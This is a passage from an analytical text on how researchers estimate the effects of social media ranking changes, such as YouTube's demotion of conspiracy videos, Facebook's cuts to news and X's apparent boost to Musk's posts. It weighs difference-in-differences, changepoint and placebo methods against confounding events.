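About 790,000 videos from 65 mainstream news organisations served as a control. For each set of videos, Buntain and colleagues used a regression to predict the day's links from the total number of YouTube links and the previous day's links to that set. The regression also included terms for an immediate change at the announcement and a daily trend after it. The table gives the change in each set's average share of YouTube links, then the regression results.

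| Set | Twitter: share of links | Twitter: regression | Reddit: share of links | Reddit: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −21% | −0.8% a day | −41% | −0.6% a day |
| Alternative channels | −5% | −0.4% a day | −19% | −0.3% a day |
| Conspiracy channels | +29% | no significant change | +5% | step of about +16% |
| Mainstream news | +46% | +0.2% a day | +19% | step of about +10%, then +0.1% a day |

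On both sites, links to the conspiracy videos and the alternative channels declined while links to mainstream news increased. This pattern is consistent with demotion on YouTube reducing sharing elsewhere, but several features of the study weaken that inference.

Another change at YouTube could have affected the Twitter results. On 1 February, a week after the announcement, YouTube removed a tool that automatically tweeted about creators' activity, and the proportion of tweets with YouTube links dropped at once. Buntain and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each set with all YouTube links, which works if every kind of creator had used the tool equally. If conspiracy creators had relied on it more than news organisations, their share would have fallen even if the algorithm change had no effect. The tool did not post to Reddit, so the decline there is better evidence.

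The way Faddoul and colleagues found the conspiracy videos may also have produced part of the decline. They searched only the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often each day. Once YouTube stopped recommending new conspiracy videos, those videos could no longer enter the set, and Buntain and colleagues would not have counted links to them. The count could fall even if Reddit users kept sharing as many conspiracy videos as before. Links to all videos from the conspiracy channels, recommended or not, did not fall. Buntain and colleagues suggest that these channels may have moved to milder material, or that YouTube may have started recommending the channels' less extreme videos instead.

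The regression also has no separate term for a trend before the announcement, unlike the standard interrupted time series equation. If people were already losing interest in a set, some of that loss could show up in the slope after 25 January.

The drop in links followed the drop in recommendations more closely for the conspiracy videos than for the alternative channels. Links to the conspiracy videos fell in April, when YouTube's recommendations of them also fell. Buntain and colleagues cite another dataset in which the alternative channels' share of recommendations dropped from 7.8% in the first half of February to 0.4% in the second, yet links to those channels did not taper off until mid-May. That later decline may have occurred because YouTube had begun removing videos ahead of a ban on white supremacist content, which it announced in June. But just 7.7% of the set had disappeared by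 July, so removals explain the decline only if the missing videos were among the most shared.

Mainstream news was an imperfect control because YouTube was promoting it. In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* described efforts to raise "authoritative" sources and reported that consumption of its news partners' channels had grown by 60% that year. The gap between news and conspiracy videos therefore reflects the promotion of news as well as the demotion of conspiracy videos.

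The study provides little evidence about YouTube's own users. Someone who posts a link may have found the video through a recommendation, so fewer recommendations could lead to fewer links. But many viewers never share what they watch, and those who share conspiracy videos may be keen enough to find them through subscriptions or search. Casual viewing could therefore fall sharply with little effect on links, or links could become rarer while committed viewers watched as much as ever. Buntain and colleagues acknowledge that total views may not have fallen. YouTube reported a 70% drop in US watch time from recommendations of this content on channels that viewers did not subscribe to, but that figure excludes viewing through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites.

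### The jump in engagement with Elon Musk's account

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally. Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that engagement with Musk's posts rose sharply from about that date. X had announced no ranking change, but they concluded that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift" in Musk's favour (quoted in The Independent).

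The study that Iyer (2024) describes in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* used data from 1 January to 25 October 2024. The researchers located the break with a cumulative-sum test, which adds up, day by day, how far a series lies above or below its average. The running total changes direction where the level shifts. They then used difference-in-differences to compare Musk's account with other prominent political accounts.

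| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column is Musk's growth factor divided by that of the other accounts. For views, 2.38 divided by 1.57 is 1.52, so Musk's views ended up 52% higher than if they had grown at the same rate as the other accounts' views. Raw counts make the gap look larger. Iyer reports an estimated boost of 6.4 million views, but Musk's posts had already averaged about 4.4 million more views than the other accounts' posts. Growth of 57% for everyone would have widened that lead by 2.5 million without any special treatment.

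One explanation is that X changed its ranking to show Musk's posts to more people. It had reportedly done so before, in 2023, when Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after his tweet about the Super Bowl drew less attention than one from President Joe Biden.

The other explanation is public interest. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025), an analysis of social media posts about the shooting, found that these posts surged and the shooting quickly became the dominant topic. People who wanted to know about the attack, or what the owner of X thought of it, had good reason to look at Musk's account. *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a Pixel Envy blog post with the same title as the study, objects that Graham and Andrejevic's technical report never mentions the assassination attempt, although their article about the research does.

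Public interest could also have raised Musk's reach without any change to the algorithm. A recommender that promotes posts with high predicted engagement will show a suddenly popular account to more people. Iyer quotes Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the study, as saying it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

The comparison accounts can rule out some causes. If more people had started using X, or if X had begun counting views more generously, all the accounts should have grown by similar percentages, so neither would explain why Musk's grew faster. But the comparison can't rule out causes specific to Musk, such as his endorsement of Trump. The "after" period also lasted more than three months, during which Musk campaigned for Trump, gave large sums to the campaign effort and interviewed Trump live on X. The averages include the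 effects of all this as well as whatever happened in July.

The accounts were also few and unlike one another. In a second analysis, Graham and Andrejevic compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones and found a break on 14 July. The Republican accounts gained about 952,000 more views, but retweets did not differ significantly by party. Pixel Envy points out that the Democrats in the sample were politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. One of the Democrats, Kamala Harris, replaced Biden as the party's presidential candidate within weeks of the shooting, which would have drawn attention to her account whatever X did.

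Retweets per view provide a little more evidence. For the comparison accounts, they rose by about 61%. If X had only shown the posts to more people, the ratio would probably have stayed level or fallen, because the extra viewers would tend to be less interested. The rise suggests that people had become more eager to share political posts. Musk's retweets per view rose by only 42%, which could mean that X pushed his posts to a wider, less enthusiastic audience, or equally that many curious people came to read them after seeing them in the news.

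X could settle the matter by releasing a log of its ranking changes and the scores that its system gave Musk's posts before and after 13 July. When Pixel Envy wrote about the study, X had not updated its published code since July 2023. View counts for each feed would also help outsiders. A ranking change would not alter the order of posts in the chronological "Following" feed, so an equal rise in views there would point to public interest as the cause. A rise only in the algorithmic feed would be harder to interpret, because an unchanged recommender would also promote popular posts. Researchers would then need to check whether Musk's posts got more views than other accounts' posts that had drawn the same early response. They could also compare his political posts with his posts about rockets or cars, since interest in the endorsement should have raised the reach of the political posts more.

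### Announcements, rollouts and bundled changes

X had announced nothing, but even an announcement may not tell researchers when a change took effect. YouTube described its demotion of borderline videos as "a gradual change" that would at first affect a very small set of videos in the United States. Faddoul and colleagues collected recommendations every day for 15 months, starting from the latest videos of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They did not see a consistent decline in conspiracy videos until April, more than two months after the announcement.

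Using the wrong start date can change the estimated size and shape of an effect. Buntain and colleagues had 127 days of data from the announcement onwards, 66 of them before April. Suppose demotion began on 1 April and immediately cut sharing by 40%. Average sharing after the announcement would then be only 19% lower than before it, and a regression with a slope would show a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. When Buntain and colleagues applied their model to YouTube's own recommendations of conspiracy videos, they found a significant downward slope from 25 January. This confirms that recommendations fell, but not when the fall began. Facebook's changes raise the same problem, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) concludes that uncertain rollout dates make it impossible to link its estimates to individual changes.

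Waiting longer for an effect gives other events more time to interfere. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a Bayesian structural time-series model to study Facebook's June 2016 decision to favour posts from friends and family. The political share of posts did not change significantly for two years, then rose by up to 9.1% after four. By that time Facebook had made another major ranking change, in January 2018, and the United States was in a pandemic and another presidential campaign, so it would be very hard to attribute the rise to the 2016 decision.

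Platforms also make many changes at once. YouTube said in January 2019 that it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year. By December, it had made more than 30 intended to reduce borderline content and misinformation. A before-and-after study can estimate the combined effect of these changes, which may be all a regulator wants to know, but it can't identify which ones worked. Another platform would therefore not know which to copy.

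Platforms often choose when to act because of events that also affect the outcome. Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, reports that YouTube's announcement came a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of its recommendations. Such criticism can make viewers more wary and lead creators to delete videos, whatever the recommender does. The announcement also followed a peak in conspiracy recommendations. Faddoul and colleagues found that conspiracy videos fell from almost 10% of the recommendations they collected at the end of 2018 to a low of 3% around the start of June 2019. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, as with the company's earlier action against clickbait. Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 US election also coincided with the intense political news that had prompted them.

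Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, discuss these problems for opinion polls that are under way when something unexpected happens. They distinguish simultaneous events, which coincide with the event under study, from collateral events, which that event sets off. Musk's endorsement was a collateral event of the shooting. Researchers can count collateral events as part of the treatment if they want the combined effect of a shock and the reactions to it, but not if they want the effect of ranking alone.

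### Three events in two weeks

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, relax its rules on speech and recommend more political content on Facebook and Instagram. Late on 18 January, TikTok shut down for US users because of a law that required its Chinese owner to sell it. It came back the next day. Trump was inaugurated on 20 January.

Suppose a researcher finds that Americans reacted to many more political posts on Instagram in late January than in December. Meta's new approach to political content could have caused this, but so could an influx of TikTok users or interest in the new president. Comparing the United States with Canada would not separate these explanations, because all three events affected Americans most. The events were also connected, since Meta changed its policies as it prepared for a new administration, and TikTok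 thanked Trump when it restored its service.

A researcher could avoid the shutdown and the inauguration by looking only at 7 to 17 January, but those eleven days may be too few for a gradual change to take effect. Major wildfires also broke out in Los Angeles on 7 January and dominated the news for much of that period. Fact-checking in the United States did not end until April, so the January data can't show the effect of ending it.

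### Ways to reduce the problem

A narrow window around the change excludes more distant events, provided the change was abrupt and researchers know when it happened, but it measures only the immediate response. Hourly data would help to isolate the effect of TikTok's shutdown, which lasted less than a day. It would help much less with Musk, because his endorsement came so soon after the shooting.

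Researchers can date a rollout by measuring recommendations directly, as Faddoul and colleagues did. They have to start collecting before the change begins, because they can't find out later what a platform recommended. The recommendations they collect must also resemble what users see. Faddoul and colleagues collected theirs without logging in, so their data contain no personalised recommendations.

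Tests on placebo dates can show that a large change is not unusual. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) studied a policy under which Weibo, a Chinese social network, paid users for notes that correct misleading posts. Comment volume fell by 61.7%, but the same analysis at 19 earlier dates gave such variable results that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

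Surveys have a similar problem. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on polls from 40 countries. Standard methods found effects where there was no event at more than twice the intended rate of 5%. Placebo dates can correct for ordinary fluctuations of this kind. They are less useful for 13 July 2024, when someone shot at a presidential candidate and the platform's owner endorsed that candidate, because few earlier days are comparable.

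Researchers can often learn more by looking for a pattern that the ranking change would produce and the concurrent event would not. "People You May Know" produced such a pattern by increasing the number of triangles per friendship. For YouTube, researchers could check whether sharing fell first for the videos that lost recommendations first, which a general loss of interest in conspiracies would not easily explain. They would need daily recommendation counts for each video and some evidence that YouTube was not demoting videos whose popularity was already fading.

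If a platform withdraws a change, researchers can test its effect a second time. When an outcome moves after the change is introduced and moves back after it is withdrawn, other events could explain the pattern only if they coincided with both dates and had opposite effects. If the outcome does not move back, the result is harder to interpret, because a feed's effects can persist after it is switched off, as they did in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues.

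## Comparisons with a platform or group that did not change

An election or a terrorist attack usually affects several platforms at once, while a ranking change affects only one. If a second platform or a group of users did not get the change, researchers can use difference-in-differences over the same weeks to subtract anything that affected both equally. How well this rules out other explanations depends on where the comparison group came from.

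### The same newspapers on two platforms

In March 2016, Twitter switched its users from a chronological feed to one that put the tweets most likely to interest them at the top. Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz measured the effect on engagement with German newspapers' tweets, using the same newspapers' Facebook posts as the comparison. *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024) reports that likes rose by 20% and retweets by 15% within 30 days of the switch. Outlets and topics that were already popular gained most, and sensational stories gained more than quality news.

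Comparing the same newspapers on both platforms controls for causes that come from the newspaper or the news itself. A newspaper that hires a better social media editor or breaks a big story should do better on both. Most newspapers should also do better on both after an event like the Brussels bombings, which happened in the same month as Twitter's switch.

But an event can affect the two platforms by different amounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bombings raised engagement with newspapers by 30% on Twitter, where many people follow breaking news, and by only 15% on Facebook. The comparison would then show a false effect of about 13% (1.30 / 1.15 = 1.13), nearly as large as the reported rise in retweets.

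Facebook had also just changed its buttons, adding "reactions" such as love and anger alongside the like in late February 2016. If people gradually used these in place of likes, a count of Facebook likes alone would fall, and Twitter likes would appear to rise by comparison. Comparisons based on retweets are less vulnerable to this problem.

Newspapers may also change what they post when a ranking changes. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examines two updates in 2013 and 2014 that favoured quality news. German newspapers responded by posting about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook, relative to their print editions. If newspapers adapted to Twitter's ranking in a similar way, some of the extra likes went to tweets they would not otherwise have posted, and the estimate combines the effect of the ranking with the effect of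 the new tweets.

Twitter's timeline was not purely chronological before the switch. brutkasten's *Twitter* (2016), an Austrian news report from 11 February, says some users could already turn on the ranked timeline. Online Journalism Blog's *Twitter’s algorithm changes make it key that journalists take control* notes that Twitter had introduced "While you were away", a selection of missed tweets, about a year earlier. Dujeancourt and Garz therefore estimated the effect of a large increase in ranking, which is probably smaller than the effect of adding ranking to a timeline that had none.

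Their result also doesn't show that Twitter users liked more tweets overall. When one tweet moves up a feed, others move down, so the newspapers may have gained likes that would otherwise have gone to other accounts. Some of the popular newspapers' gains may likewise have come from less popular newspapers.

### Local parties on Facebook and Twitter

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) compared engagement with the pages of more than a thousand local US parties. Using a changepoint model, the researchers estimated that engagement shifted in the Republicans' favour in autumn 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the data ran from January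 2016 to August 2021 and that no similar rise occurred on Twitter.

Kissell, in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts on Facebook:

| | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

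Republican shares grew about three times as much as Democratic shares, even though Democratic parties posted more often in the first half of 2019.

The study compares Republicans with Democrats and Facebook with Twitter. The first comparison removes the effect of anything that raised engagement with all local parties, such as general interest in the November 2018 midterm elections. The second removes the effect of anything that made Republican supporters equally more active on both platforms. The remaining difference reflects something that favoured Republicans, mainly on Facebook, from the autumn of 2018. This could be a ranking change, but it could also be a campaign that organised Republican volunteers through Facebook.

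The delay weakens the case that the change announced in January, in particular, caused the Republican rise. Democratic posts still got nearly 50% more shares than Republican ones in the first half of 2018, almost all of which came after the announcement. If the January change was the cause, it must have taken effect slowly, or Facebook must have adjusted it later in the year. Reuning told Kissell that the autumn date matched information in documents leaked from Facebook in 2021. This gives some support to a later adjustment, but a platform that often changes its ranking will have made some change near almost any date a model might estimate.

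Reuning and colleagues write only that "it seems possible" that changes in how Facebook rated content led to the Republican advantage in shares. When the paper came out, Reuning posted that "without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change". Engadget, however, attributed the advantage to the algorithm change in its headline without qualification.

### Referrals to news sites

In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) studied the same friends-first change together with a less publicised demotion of "engagement bait", meaning posts that press people to like, share, vote or comment. Facebook demoted engagement bait on 18 December 2017 and began favouring posts from friends and family on 29 January 2018. Chiou and Tucker used data from comScore, which tracks the browsing of more than two million US panellists, to count monthly visits to 136 news sites from Facebook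 and from Twitter. They used Twitter as the comparison because, they write, it did not change its algorithm during the period.

After Facebook demoted engagement bait, its referrals fell by 14% relative to Twitter's. The standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of 27% to a rise of 1.5%, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. The decline was concentrated among the newest quarter of sites, whose referrals fell by about 37%, while referrals to the oldest quarter hardly changed. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites relied more on engagement bait because they had fewer loyal readers. Sites that were better at attracting traffic from search engines seemed to recover by January.

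The friends-first change had no significant effect, although publishers had expected to lose many readers because of it. Chiou and Tucker suggest that people may have found news elsewhere on Facebook, or that most news was already reaching them through friends. But the estimate, a further fall of 4%, has a 95% range from a fall of 19% to a rise of 14%, so the data don't rule out a substantial loss. The data end in March 2018, two months after the change, so they provide no evidence about Facebook's later cuts to news.

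The test for earlier trends is less reassuring than Chiou and Tucker suggest. They had data from only two months before the first change in this analysis, October and November 2017, and tested whether Facebook referrals shifted relative to Twitter between them. They estimated a fall of about 20%, which was not statistically significant but was larger than the 14% fall they attribute to the demotion. If Facebook referrals were already falling at close to that rate relative to Twitter, the demotion might explain none of the 14%. Their analysis also counts all of December as after the change, although more than half the month came before it, which would make a real effect look smaller.

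Chiou and Tucker also found that after Facebook demoted engagement bait, log-offs from the site fell by about 20% relative to Twitter, which they took as a sign that users were having a better time. Their regression fits nine coefficients to 12 observations, one for each platform in each of six months. Only one platform had changed, so an unusual few months at either company could have produced the same result.

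### Whether the comparison platform stayed the same

Cross-platform studies assume that nothing important changed on the comparison platform, which is hard to assume of Twitter. In March 2017, nine months before Facebook demoted engagement bait, a Twitter product manager said in Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017) that the company's algorithm changed "on an almost daily to weekly basis". In November 2017, Twitter doubled the maximum length of most tweets to 280 characters, which could have affected how often people clicked through to an article.

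Small, frequent changes might roughly cancel out over several months. But Chiou and Tucker's standard errors do not account for a change on Twitter that affects all 136 sites in the same month, so the ranges above are probably too narrow.

Cross-platform studies also assume no interference, meaning that a change on one platform does not affect the comparison platform. But people can move between platforms, and companies can shift their efforts. *Impact of Engagement Allocation Across Social Platform Modalities on E-Commerce Performance* (2025) found that Facebook's 2018 News Feed change affected how companies' engagement was spread across platforms, but only for companies that had relied heavily on Facebook.

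How much the movement of likes between platforms biases the comparison depends on the platforms' sizes. In Germany in early 2016, Facebook had 94% of news recommendations on social media, according to TU Dresden's *Longitudinal Study about Social Media Usage* (2016), which leaves at most 6% for Twitter. If likes were divided in the same way, a 20% rise on Twitter would have reduced Facebook's total by only about 1%, even if every extra like had come from Facebook. Such movement is therefore not a serious objection to Dujeancourt and Garz's result. Twitter's small audience is more of a problem for the parallel trends assumption, because people who used a niche service for news may have reacted differently from Facebook users to the same events.

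A small shift of activity between platforms distorts the comparison much more when the larger platform is the one that changes. Chiou and Tucker's log-off data imply that Facebook had about 20 times as much activity as Twitter. Suppose news referrals were divided in the same ratio, and 1% of Facebook's moved to Twitter. Twitter's referrals would rise by 20%, and Facebook's would appear to have fallen by 17.5% relative to them. That is more than the 14% Chiou and Tucker found, although Facebook would have lost only 1% of its referrals.

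Researchers can check whether outcomes on the comparison platform also shifted by running an interrupted time series on that platform alone. If Twitter referrals jump when Facebook changes its ranking, Twitter is a poor control. Data on a third source of visits, such as direct visits by people who type in a news site's address, would show whether readers had found another route. Chiou and Tucker did not study direct visits, so their results cannot show whether people read less news.

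### Comparison groups on the same platform

If a platform gives a new feed to only some of its users, researchers can compare them with its other users. In June 2018, Reddit, a site where people post and vote in topic communities, added a News tab to its iPhone app but not its Android app. The tab showed everyone who had it the same popular posts from selected news communities. Reddit said it was testing the tab and planned to extend it to other devices, so the company does not seem to have chosen iPhone users because of how their interest in news was changing.

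*News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) compared 12,419 iPhone users with 13,710 Android users. Public Reddit data don't include a person's device, so Moehring inferred it from posts in a community for feedback on the mobile apps. The monthly probability of commenting in any featured news community rose by 3.3%, or 0.54 percentage points. It rose by about 22% for politics, 16% for technology and 80% for business, though very few people commented on business to begin with. Users also spread their comments across more topics and across publishers with more varied political leanings. Reddit added the tab alongside its existing feeds, so these results don't show what would happen if a popularity-based feed replaced a personalised one.

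This design rules out many explanations that a comparison with a second platform does not, because a Reddit outage or a change to its voting rules would affect both groups. The midterm elections could still have explained the result, since iPhone users might have been more interested in them than the comparison group was. Moehring ran a placebo test on political communities that were not in the tab and found no effect, which makes the elections an unlikely explanation.

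The groups were not cleanly separated, however. According to 9to5Mac, Reddit had launched an early version of the tab on iPhones a few weeks before June, and the June release reached "the majority of" iPhone users. Some people therefore already had the tab in the "before" period, and some still lacked it in the "after" period. Both overlaps would make the effect look smaller.

Interference is a bigger risk here than between platforms. Reddit's iPhone and Android users comment in the same threads and vote on the same posts. If the tab brings more iPhone users into a political discussion, Android users have more comments to answer and may comment more too, which would make the estimated effect too small.

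How users are classified as iPhone or Android users may also affect the results. In the April 2022 version of Moehring's paper, low-quality comments (those with more downvotes than upvotes) increased relatively more than high-quality ones in the politics and technology communities. That version assigned some people the device of the person they were replying to, and followed users for a year after the launch. The August version dropped that rule, halved the follow-up period and no longer found a clear difference in quality.

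A change made for everyone at once may still affect some accounts or actions more than others. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) studied X's decision to make likes private. The change should matter most for posts that people would be embarrassed to like in public, so the study compared accounts that share such posts with accounts whose content is less embarrassing. It also compared likes with reposts, which remained public. The comparison between accounts provides a check on general trends in activity, but the comparison with reposts is safe only if people did not start privately liking posts they would once have reposted.

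Comparing actions also helps interpret a study of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In 2012, Zhihu switched from recommending content mainly by the topics a user had subscribed to, to social filtering, which uses the activity of the people a user is connected to. Co-author Ziwei Cong says in McDonough School of Business' *The Edge* that the switch increased the formation of social ties by about 15% and reduced subscriptions to questions by about 20%. The study used the old recommendations as the baseline. Neither Cong's account nor the summary by HKUST, co-author Jia Liu's university, describes a group of users who kept the old recommendations.

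Zhihu had launched only the year before, and people on a new site make many connections as it grows, whatever the recommender does. Growth should also have raised question subscriptions, so it can't easily explain why they fell. A gradual shift from following questions to following people could explain both results, and ruling that out would require a long enough record from before the switch.

HKUST also reports that popular topics gained fewer subscribers than unpopular ones after Zhihu's switch, whereas Twitter's new ranking had favoured newspapers and topics that were already popular. Cong attributes this to social filtering, which showed ordinary users more of what their followers read, and those followers tended to have stronger niche interests. The baselines also differed, because Twitter replaced a chronological feed while Zhihu replaced one kind of personalised recommendation with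 another.

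## Facebook's reduction of news and politics measured in two ways

From 2021 to 2024, Facebook deliberately showed users less politics and news. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Szymon Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions per news post fell by 78%. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, S M Mehedi Zaman and colleagues found that the number of political posts fell by less than 1% after the policy began. These findings are compatible because reactions to news posts and the number of political posts are different outcomes.

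Besides exposure, a researcher can measure supply (the posts that pages publish) or reactions (the likes, hearts and angry faces on posts). A ranking change directly affects exposure, which in turn affects reactions because people can't react to posts they never see. Supply changes only if publishers respond. Talaga and colleagues measured reactions, while Zaman and colleagues measured supply.

### Facebook's changes from 2016 to 2025

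- June 2016: Facebook ranked posts from friends and family above posts from pages, which are the public accounts of organisations such as newspapers, shops and sports leagues.
- January 2018: It favoured posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares, and gave less space to pages.
- Early 2020: It seems to have stopped giving extra weight to reshares, in order to slow the spread of divisive and low-quality posts. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, could not find an exact date.
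- February 2021: It began testing a reduction in political content. According to Nieman Lab's *Some Facebook users will “temporarily” see less political content in their feeds* (2021), the tests covered some users in some countries and relied on an algorithm to detect political posts.
- August 2021: It announced that it would extend the tests to Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland, as Owen (2021) reported, and give less weight to signs that people would comment on or share a political post.
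- July 2022: The company, by then called Meta, applied the reduction worldwide.
- April 2023: It began using the comments on a post to help judge whether the post was political, and tried not to show people several political posts in a row.
- August 2023: It blocked news for users in Canada.
- Early 2024: It announced the closure of Facebook's separate News tab in the United States and Australia.
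- January 2025: It ended the reduction in political content.

Meta was changing other parts of the feed at the same time. In its summary of 2021, it listed the political tests alongside new controls over who could comment, a filter bar for the feed and tests that used more direct feedback from users (Meta, 2021).

The company also seems to have made unannounced changes. The Washington Times (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, described a "harsher demotion" of all content on sensitive topics, which Meta had replaced with a more gradual approach by the summer of 2022. The Desk's *News publishers complain about falling Facebook traffic* (2023) reported that traffic from Facebook to news stories had halved after an apparent algorithm change in May 2023.

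### Reactions to news posts

Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts that 40 US news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025. For comparison, they collected about 396,000 posts from 21 large pages that do not publish news, including those of the NBA, Netflix, Walmart and Chipotle. They had view counts for only some of the posts, so they used reactions as a proxy for views. Among the posts with view counts, reactions explained 63% of the variation in views.

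This shows that widely seen posts tend to get more reactions, but the number of views per reaction could still have changed between 2016 and 2024. Fraxanet and colleagues found that active engagement with links, such as likes and comments, rose steadily relative to views between 2017 and 2020. If that continued after 2021, exposure to news fell more than reactions did.

Talaga and colleagues used changepoint detection to find weeks when the level, trend or variability of reactions shifted, instead of starting from the dates of Meta's announcements, which can be unreliable. They found 11 breaks. They then used a regression to estimate average reactions per post in each of the resulting 12 periods, with a separate level for each outlet so that the outlets with the most posts would not dominate the result.

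Reactions fell 78%, from an average of 2,397 per post between April 2020 and February 2021 to 520 between June 2023 and March 2024. The starting period was unusually busy for news because it included a presidential election and much of the first year of the pandemic. The decline was about two-thirds from the average of 1,551 in the two years before that period. Two of the individual drops, from 1,793 to 1,185 in April 2022 and from 845 to 520 in June 2023, were statistically significant.

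To find out whether these drops were specific to news, the researchers used a form of difference-in-differences that compares percentage changes. Let N₀ and N₁ be average reactions per news post before and after a break, and C₀ and C₁ the same averages for the non-news pages. The estimate is a ratio of ratios:

R = (N₁ / N₀) / (C₁ / C₀)

R is 1 if both groups change by the same percentage. In April 2022, reactions to news fell to 0.66 times their earlier level, while reactions to non-news pages rose to 1.49 times theirs. R is therefore 0.66 / 1.49 = 0.44, so reactions to news were 56% lower than if they had changed by the same percentage as reactions to non-news pages. The averages in the table come from a model that includes both groups, so they differ slightly from those above.

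| Break | Reactions per news post | Reactions per non-news post | R (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 1,783 to 1,180 | 4,272 to 6,385 | 0.44 (0.22–0.90) |
| Mid-2023 | 835 to 517 | 5,477 to 7,879 | 0.43 (0.21–0.88) |
| December 2024 | 649 to 1,200 | 7,691 to 8,153 | 1.74 (0.83–3.66) |

From the peak of 2020–21 to the low of 2023–24, R is 0.12, a fall of 88% relative to the non-news pages.

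### Whether the breaks match Meta's announcements

Talaga and colleagues attribute both significant drops to Meta's reduction of news. They listed 399 changes the company had announced since 2016 and looked for major ones within a month or two of each break. That many announcements in about nine years is roughly one every eight days, so a window of one month on either side of any date will contain about seven on average. Finding an announcement near a break is therefore weak evidence that it caused the break.

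Many of the 399 concern matters such as fake accounts and location settings, and are unlikely to have affected news. That leaves fewer plausible causes near each break, but the researchers chose among them partly by whether reactions had gone up or down. For example, a break in June 2016 came nine days before Facebook announced that it would favour friends over pages, and nearly five months before the presidential election. Because reactions to news rose, the researchers attributed the break to the election. Under this rule, a fall near a demotion is treated as evidence that demotions work, but a rise is not treated as evidence against that.

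The method also gives a range of likely dates for each break, and several of the matched events lie outside it.

| Break (range of likely dates) | Matched event | Position of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 (15 February–2 May) | Tests announced, 10 February | 5 days before the range |
| 26 July 2021 (21 June–29 August) | Tests extended, 31 August | 2 days after |
| 11 April 2022 (14 March–22 May) | Tests extended again, 24 May | 2 days after |
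| | Worldwide reduction, 19 July | 58 days after |
| 26 June 2023 (22 May–6 August) | New steps against political posts, 20 April | 32 days before |
| | News blocked in Canada, 1 August | Inside |
| 9 December 2024 (11 November–12 January) | End of the reduction, 7 January | Inside |

A change can take effect some time after its announcement, but in 2022 Meta may have acted first and announced the change later. According to The Washington Times, the harsher demotion reduced views of publishers such as CNN and Fox News, and Meta had moved to a gentler approach by that summer. The report also provides direct evidence about exposure because it concerns views rather than reactions.

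The apparent change in May matches the 2023 drop better than either event in the table. The Canadian ban can't explain most of the drop. It could have caused a 38% fall on its own only if the US outlets had been getting more than a third of their reactions from Canadians, and Canada has about a ninth as many people as the United States.

The evidence that Meta's actions reduced reactions to news is stronger than the evidence linking any particular changepoint to a particular action, and Talaga and colleagues do not tie their estimates to single changes. Their p-values are probably somewhat too small, as is usual when the dates come from changepoint detection.

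In *The News Feed is not a Black Box*, McNally and Bastos (2025) instead began by building a timeline of Facebook's ranking changes from announcements, industry research and leaks. They then compared it with engagement on Facebook with a million Guardian articles from 2011 to 2020. Fixing the dates first makes it harder to choose whichever event fits the data, but researchers may miss an effect if Facebook made the change on a different date.

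### Whether non-news pages are a fair comparison

Comparing news outlets with the NBA and Walmart removes the effect of anything that changed reactions across Facebook, such as users leaving or losing the habit of clicking "like". It does not remove the effect of changes in the public's interest in news. For example, interest in Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have been fading by April 2022, which would have reduced reactions to news but not to basketball.

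Another difficulty is that the rise in reactions to non-news pages accounts for nearly half of the estimated effect at each of the two significant drops (49% and 43% on the model's logarithmic scale). If those reactions had stayed level, the estimated falls would be 34% and 38% instead of 56% and 57%.

The policy may have caused part of that rise. When Facebook moved news down the feed, other posts could take its place and collect more reactions. This interference would inflate R's estimate of the damage to news by adding the other pages' gain to the news outlets' loss.

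However, the space that news left was probably too small to explain a 49% rise. A later update to Meta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) put political content at less than 3% of what people saw. If politics and news together had filled 10% of the feed before the reduction, removing all of it and dividing the space evenly would have raised views of everything else by only about 11%. Interference could explain much more of the rise only if other large pages took most of the space.

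Facebook was also promoting video. It launched Reels, its short-video format, worldwide in February 2022, seven weeks before the April break. This may have increased reactions to sports leagues and streaming services, which have plenty of clips to post. If news outlets would have missed that growth even without the demotion, R again exaggerates the demotion's effect.

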